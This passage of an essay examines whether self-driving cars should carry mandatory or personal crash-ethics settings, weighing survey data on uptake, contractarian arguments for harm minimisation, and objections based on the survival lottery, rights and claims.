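Even a legitimate mandate could defeat its purpose of saving lives. If people dislike the compulsory setting, some will keep driving themselves, and if human drivers are much more dangerous than self-driving cars, total deaths could rise. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) calls this the utility paradox. The 2016 surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues had already found that Americans were less willing to buy a regulated self-driving car.

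Takaguchi and colleagues surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan online in 2021 and early 2022. Participants imagined that in ten years driverless cars would cost the same as ordinary cars but be safer, and rated how likely they were to buy one from 1 to 7. The survey then introduced three settings, one that saved the most people, one that saved the occupants and one that saved the pedestrians. Participants said which setting they would prefer in their own car, and how likely they were to buy a driverless car if all of them had the same setting.

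| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to buy, no setting mentioned | 74% | 82% |
| Would choose "save the most" | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Would choose "save the pedestrians" | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Would choose "save the occupants" | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Mean likelihood of buying, no setting mentioned | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| Mean likelihood if all cars save the most | 4.14 | 4.17 |

All three mandates reduced willingness to buy in both countries. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that a personal setting would produce the highest uptake. Most participants in Japan preferred a car that puts pedestrians first, which shows that real people share the preference of the couple who would rather hit the wall.

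However, the survey never asked how likely people were to buy a car with a personal setting. The 74% and 82% come from a question asked before participants read about whom the car might sacrifice, so that information, rather than the lack of choice, may explain some of the later drop. Just before the questions about mandates, participants also imagined a young relative as a passenger and then as a pedestrian, and these prompts had a large effect. With a relative in the car, the share of British participants choosing to save the occupants rose from 23.4% to 57%.

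Other figures in the data support the conclusion better. 76.9% of British and 78.9% of Japanese participants would buy under at least one of the three mandates, more than would buy under any single mandate. Most of them might also buy a car with a personal setting, though someone who would buy if every car spared pedestrians might not if her neighbours could choose a selfish setting.

All these figures are stated intentions about a product that participants could not yet buy. They can't show what people would do at a dealership, after years of seeing the cars on the road, or when the alternative is a taxi whose settings they never see. The participants were volunteers from online survey pools and were not representative of either country.

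An invented example illustrates how much the uptake of self-driving cars matters. Suppose 1,000 people would die each year if everyone drove manually, and only 100 if everyone used harm-minimising self-driving cars. Suppose also that selfish settings raise deaths from self-driving cars by half, as in the three-person example. This second assumption favours the mandate, because it treats every remaining death as the result of a crash dilemma and every user as selfish.

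| Deaths per year (illustration) | From manual cars | From self-driving cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal setting, 70% uptake | 300 | 105 | 405 |
| Harm-minimising mandate, 50% uptake | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Personal setting, manual driving banned | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Harm-minimising mandate, manual driving banned | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The mandate saves 55 lives among users of self-driving cars and the people they meet, but loses 200 because more people drive themselves. To match the personal setting, it would need an uptake of about 66%, so it could deter no more than 4 people in 100. If self-driving cars prevented only half of all deaths instead of nine-tenths, the mandate would lead to fewer deaths, 750 against 825. But that result depends on the generous assumption about selfish settings. If they raised deaths by only a tenth, the personal setting would again lead to fewer deaths,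 685 against 750.

This is awkward for Gogoll and Müller because their contractarian argument relies on minimising expected deaths. A person who doesn't know which road user she will be has to count deaths caused by manual cars too, so given the numbers in the first two rows, she would choose the personal setting. Takaguchi and colleagues make the same point about choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own position.

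A state could also try to keep buyers by offering a subsidy. Takaguchi and colleagues estimate, from participants' choices between cars at different prices, that about £4,000 might persuade Japanese buyers to accept the "save the most" setting. They also mention that insurers might charge more for other settings. That would discourage selfish choices without forbidding them, but it would do little to stop people who can easily afford the premium.

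### If manual driving were illegal

The last two rows of the table show that the uptake objection no longer applies if manual driving is banned. Takaguchi and colleagues make an exception for this case and suggest that a state could allow personal settings at first, then impose a common one after self-driving cars have largely replaced manual ones.

Müller and Gogoll (2020) have themselves defended such a ban. In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, they argue that once self-driving cars are significantly safer, the state should exclude manually driven cars from regular traffic, and they propose a way to accommodate people who love driving. They do not renew their case for a mandatory setting in the article, and they write in a note that whether it is desirable to let everyone choose an ethics setting is "a different matter".

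The ban would answer the uptake objection to the mandate only late in the transition, because it assumes cars that are already much safer. The ban also rests on a principle similar to the one behind the reply about paternalism. Müller and Gogoll stress that the risks people impose on one another in traffic are not negligible, and that people do not accept them without some compensation. This principle supports the ban more strongly than the mandate, because a worse driver endangers others on every trip, while a selfish setting matters only in a rare kind of crash.

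The Ethics Commission is more reluctant, holding that a general gain in safety cannot by itself justify making automated cars compulsory, and that freedom includes the freedom not to use a technology. That freedom matters to the woman who objects to harm minimisation, because she can avoid the mandatory setting by driving herself as long as manual driving is legal. If the state also bans manual driving, she can no longer travel by car without accepting a rule she believes is wrong.

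## Whether harm minimisation is the right rule for everyone

The prisoner's dilemma gives the state a reason to impose a common rule, but does not show which rule it should be. If every car had to brake in its lane, or to spare pedestrians first, users could no longer shift danger onto each other by choosing selfish settings. So a person can accept the case against personal settings and still reject harm minimisation. Hübner and White think Gogoll and Müller's contractarian argument leads to the wrong rule.

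### Who has an equal chance

Hübner and White compare the argument to one by the economist John Harsanyi, who asked how a just society would distribute its resources. In Harsanyi's model, a society has N positions, and a person choosing between distributions assumes that she has a 1/N chance of landing in each. If Uᵢ is the utility of position i, meaning how well things go for whoever occupies it, her expected utility is:

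EU = Σᵢ (1/N × Uᵢ) = (Σᵢ Uᵢ) / N

The right-hand side is the society's average utility. A person who wants the best prospects for herself will therefore choose the distribution with the highest average, as an average utilitarian would. Gogoll and Müller's argument has the same form, with seats in a crash as the positions and survival as the utility.

The two arguments differ in why the person doesn't know her position. Harsanyi imposes ignorance as a moral constraint, because someone who knew she would be rich might favour the rich. Real people do know such things, but fairness requires them to choose as if they didn't. Gogoll and Müller treat ignorance as a fact, arguing that nobody can foresee where she will be in a future crash. This keeps moral premises out of their argument, but it also means the argument works only for people who really are ignorant in this way.

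People who don't know where they will be in a crash may still know that some positions are more likely than others. An electrician who drives alone from job to job can't predict her next crash, but she knows she will probably be alone in the car when it happens. The table below shows the three-person example again, assuming that people know in advance who travels alone.

| Risk of death (illustration) | All cars minimise harm | All cars are selfish |
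|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of every seat | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Always travels alone | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always travels in the pair | 0 | 1/2 |

The electrician is safer if every car is selfish than if every car minimises harm, so she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller want her to accept the mandate, but she has no self-interested reason to do so. The mandate would make her safer only if she were alone in fewer than half of these crashes.

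A contractarian argument has to give each person a reason to agree. People gain on average from harm minimisation, because whenever a larger group and a smaller group crash, more people are in the larger one. But that average gain doesn't give the electrician a reason to agree.

Gogoll and Müller's own note on car-sharing is hard to reconcile with the equal-chance assumption. Anyone who could lower her risk by sharing a car has some control over her position and some idea of what it will be.

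A defender could reply that a law lasts for decades. The electrician may one day drive her children to school, and people she loves ride in other cars. This brings her prospects closer to the average but doesn't guarantee that harm minimisation is in her interest. The defender could instead follow Harsanyi and require her to ignore what she knows, because that is fair. This repairs the argument but adds a moral premise, and Gogoll and Müller appealed to self-interest to avoid needing one.

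### The survival lottery

Hübner and White also point out that Harsanyi was distributing resources, whereas Gogoll and Müller are distributing injuries and deaths. They think this brings the argument uncomfortably close to John Harris's 1975 thought experiment, the "survival lottery".

Harris imagines a society that has perfected organ transplants and given everyone a number. Whenever two or more patients will die for lack of organs, a computer draws a number at random, and doctors kill the person who holds it and share out her organs. Harris argues that self-interest favours the scheme, because a person is more likely to need an organ than to lose the draw. If there are two patients and one healthy person, and someone is equally likely to be any of the three, the lottery cuts that person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. In the three-person crash, harm minimisation reduces the risk by the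 same amount compared with a rule that always spares the lone person.

Harris acknowledges that people still find it unacceptable to kill the healthy person chosen in his survival lottery. Hübner and White conclude that self-interest is an incomplete test. If the lottery passes that test, then passing it is no reason to let a car plough into a roadside café to save its passengers.

Bracanović uses the lottery to predict how the public would react to a mandate. In a similar example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, a healthy man goes to hospital for routine tests while five patients there need organs. Most utilitarians would refuse to kill him for his organs, because once people heard of the practice they would distrust doctors and avoid hospitals. Bracanović expects a harm-minimising mandate to cause fear in the same way. The man would die only because he was outnumbered in the hospital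 that day, and a pedestrian could die for the same reason on a street. The hospital case also requires a rare tissue match, whereas most people are near traffic every day.

One reply is that ordinary crashes already kill people without causing general dread, and that a mandate would make such deaths less likely. Bracanović answers that a supporter of the survival lottery could say the same about hospital patients, but the lottery would still terrify people. People may also, "perhaps irrationally", care more about protecting their families or making their own decisions than about statistics.

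The first answer assumes that people would see the mandate as they see the lottery, which is the point in dispute. The lottery sends doctors after people who were in no danger, whereas pedestrians already live with drivers who swerve. Bracanović calls the comparison conceptual and does not claim to settle how people would react. But a utilitarian objection based on fear depends on how afraid people would be, and pedestrians might be more afraid of selfish cars than of harm-minimising ones.

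Bracanović's other objection, which doesn't depend on fear, comes from Kant's rule that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Bracanović argues that the state would break this rule by sacrificing one person without her consent to save several. But a car that swerves onto the pavement doesn't use the pedestrian it hits the way doctors would use a healthy man if they killed him to give his organs to five dying patients. The five would die without the man's organs, whereas the car's passengers would be just as safe if the pavement were empty. A car would use somebody as the doctors do only if it hit her to cushion its own crash.

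Many philosophers think this kind of difference matters. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), Nyholm follows Frances Kamm in asking why a bystander may divert a trolley onto one person to save five, but a doctor may not take one patient's organs to save five. If the bystander may act, the survival lottery alone cannot show that a car may never swerve into one person to save several.

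### Involved and uninvolved people

Hübner and White try to explain what is wrong with the lottery in a way that also applies to roads. They distinguish people involved in an impending crash from people who are not. They argue that cars should still minimise harm among the involved, but should not drive into an uninvolved person to do so, even if more people die as a result. The clearest example is a pedestrian on the pavement. They offer two reasons for protecting her, one based on rights and one on claims, and deliberately do not choose between them.

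The rights reading comes from Philippa Foot. A negative right is a right not to be harmed by others, and a positive right is a right to their help. Foot thought doctors may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a little, and let a sixth who needs all of it die, because only positive rights are at stake. But she thought they may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs, because his negative right outranks their positive rights. On this reading, a person is uninvolved if inaction by the car would leave her unharmed. The pedestrian has a negative right not to be run over by the car, while the passengers have only a positive right to be rescued.

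Foot's own trolley case is a problem for this reading. In her version the trolley's driver decides, and he will kill somebody whichever way he steers. Either choice violates negative rights, so he should kill one person instead of five. If a self-driving car is like Foot's driver, harm minimisation is the right rule.

Hübner and White respond that the program's designer is more like a bystander at a switch, who would merely let the five die by doing nothing. But Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander version, argued in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley, so the comparison does little to support a ban on swerving. A company that puts a heavy machine on the road and controls how it moves also seems more like a driver than a passer-by.

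The claims reading comes from another of Thomson's cases. Five workmen on the main track know the danger and earn extra pay for it. A picnicker is on the side track at the mayor's invitation, with his guarantee that it is safe. If the mayor must decide where the trolley goes, Thomson thinks he should let the five workmen die, because the picnicker has a stronger claim against him. On this reading, a person is uninvolved if she could reasonably expect to be safe and had not accepted the risks of traffic. A pedestrian on the pavement may never use a self-driving car, and may even object to motor traffic altogether.

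Both readings forbid a car to swerve onto the pavement and kill her, but they disagree about other people.

| Person at risk | Rights reading | Claims reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the pavement, whom the car would hit only by swerving | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
| Driver in the next lane, whom the car would hit only by swerving | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Pedestrian on the pavement, when the car is already skidding towards her | Involved | Uninvolved |

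Suppose the skidding car could steer back onto the road and hit the driver in the next lane. Under the rights reading it must carry on towards the pedestrian, and under the claims reading it must hit the driver. An engineer would have to choose between the two readings to program the car for this crash, but Hübner and White leave that question open.

The claims reading also preserves much more of Gogoll and Müller's rule. Everyone in the three-person example has entered traffic, so under this reading the cars should minimise harm among them. Under the rights reading, a car heading for the pair may not turn towards the third person.

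German criminal law already protects the pedestrian on the pavement in a similar way. According to *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, the driver of a full school bus is not justified in running over a pedestrian on the pavement, even if hitting the obstacle ahead would kill everyone on board. The law may excuse him because he would otherwise have to sacrifice himself. A programmer who makes the same decision could hardly claim that excuse, because his own life is not at risk.

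Gogoll and Müller's footnote leaves open whether "all people affected" includes the pedestrian. Hübner and White reply that the contractarian argument gives Gogoll and Müller no principled way to treat her differently, because a person who doesn't know her position is as likely to be the pedestrian as anyone else. Suppose a car can save its five passengers only by swerving and killing one pedestrian. Someone who doesn't know which of the six she is has a 1/6 risk of death if the car swerves and a 5/6 risk if it doesn't, so her interest in surviving favours the swerve. Whether the pedestrian would otherwise have been safe, or had accepted any risk, doesn't change these odds.

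Narrowing the meaning of "affected" would not help the pedestrian. If "affected" covered only people in vehicles, a harm-minimising car would not count her death and might kill her to save a passenger from a broken arm. To protect her, the state would have to add a separate rule against hitting pedestrians.

Contractarians have some room to add a constraint like Hübner and White's, which the two suggest would appeal to people who want to be sure that in some positions no car will ever target them. That wish is self-interested, and a person might accept a slightly higher risk of death so that she could sit outside a café without watching the traffic. But the protection would last only as long as enough people wanted it. Someone who never rides in cars has a stronger reason to refuse a rule that makes her a target, but she can act on that reason only if she knows that she never rides, which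 contradicts the equal-chance assumption.

An absolute rule against endangering uninvolved people would be unworkable, because almost any manoeuvre carries a tiny risk to somebody nearby. Hübner and White argue that fixed constraints work better under uncertainty than calculations of total harm, and that they make a car easier for other drivers to predict. A car that stays off the pavement also doesn't need to determine how many people are in each vehicle, which Hölzer points out current systems cannot always do. But somebody still has to decide how small the risk to a pedestrian must be before a car may impose it to save five people.

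### Other rules from a similar contract

Contract reasoning doesn't always lead to harm minimisation. Nyholm describes an argument by Derek Leben, who draws on the philosopher John Rawls to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Leben concludes that they would want cars to protect whoever is most vulnerable in a crash.

Suppose a car can either swerve, which gives one person a 90% chance of dying, or brake, which gives each of two others a 60% chance. Swerving leads to 0.9 expected deaths and braking to 1.2, so a harm-minimising car would swerve. Leben's rule would instead make the car brake, because then nobody's risk of dying is higher than 60%.

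Geoff Keeling objects that Leben misinterprets Rawls and is also wrong about what it is rational to choose. The invented case gives some support to the second objection. A person with an equal chance of being any of the three people in it has a 30% risk of death if the car swerves and a 40% risk if it brakes. If all she wants is to survive, she has no reason to prefer the 40% risk, however cautious she is. Caution could matter when injuries vary in severity, since she might accept a higher chance of a broken leg to avoid a small chance of paralysis. She would then have to decide how much worse paralysis is, which the instruction to minimise harm doesn't specify.

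*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) describes another contractarian approach, which first rules out any manoeuvre that endangers road users who had no part in creating the dilemma. The car then minimises the largest expected harm to any one person while keeping the harm to everyone else below a threshold, such as a certain probability of severe injury. So a rule that its supporters call contractarian can protect uninvolved people, but the paper's justification for protecting them is that they may not have known about the risk or chosen to take it. This is the kind of reason Thomson gives for sparing the picnicker, and it doesn't follow from an interest in surviving.

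Nyholm objects to both Leben's argument and Gogoll and Müller's because they set moral values aside and ask what self-interested people would choose. After a fatal crash, Nyholm argues, people will want to know whether a moral value or principle directly justifies what the car did. A dead woman's family might not be satisfied to hear that the rule had improved her chances beforehand, and that claim would be false if she was the electrician who always drove alone.

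This objection weakens the contractarian argument more than it weakens harm minimisation itself, because a supporter of the rule can defend it directly by citing the lives the car saved. That defence revives the disagreement between utilitarians and deontologists that Gogoll and Müller wanted to avoid. Nyholm has since argued for combining several methods in ethics, which might leave contract reasoning a role alongside moral principles.

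Gogoll and Müller have defended their approach in an eight-page chapter listed on Müller's CV, "Defending the order ethics approach to the ethics of crashing", in *Evolving Business Ethics* (2022), edited by Christoph Lütge and Marianne Thejls Ziegler. Müller and Lütge had earlier connected order ethics to contractarianism and business ethics. No title on the CV mentions Hübner and White, Bracanović or Nyholm, so it is uncertain whether Gogoll and Müller have answered any of them directly.

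### Cars with no ethics setting

Bracanović objects to programming a car to choose one human life over another, and so proposes cars with no ethics setting of this kind. Bracanović concedes that a harm-minimising mandate would save more lives, but argues that how a society saves lives also matters. For example, many people reject torturing kidnappers even where it could save someone.

Bracanović concedes more than necessary by assuming that cars without ethics settings would prevent 80% of road deaths and that ethics settings would prevent the remaining 20%. No setting could prevent all of that 20%, because somebody gets hurt in a crash dilemma whatever rule the car follows.

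Bracanović's proposal makes the most sense as a limit on what the program may consider, since a car without a crash rule will still hit somebody. A car that brakes in its lane without counting or classifying people does not choose between them, even if its designers can predict whom it will tend to hit. But if the state required every car to brake this way, it would still impose a common crash rule.

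Bracanović claims that cars with no ethics setting would cause fewer deaths than selfish cars. But in the three-person example, if cars with no setting are equally likely to kill the person alone or the pair, they cause an average of 1.5 deaths, the same as when every car is selfish. Cars with no setting cause fewer deaths only if selfish cars tend to kill more people than they protect, as when a lone commuter's car swerves into a bus queue. The selfish setting saves more lives when a car carrying five people could save them by hitting one pedestrian.

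Bracanović also thinks a harm-minimising car is unfair to its victim, who dies only because she was in the wrong place at the wrong time. The same could be true of someone who dies because a car with no ethics setting braked too late, although nobody programmed that car to kill her for the sake of others. This difference may be a good reason to keep cars off the pavement even if more passengers die. But a ban on comparing lives would also stop a car on the road from turning away from five people towards one, even if all six had accepted the same risks and had equal claims to be spared.
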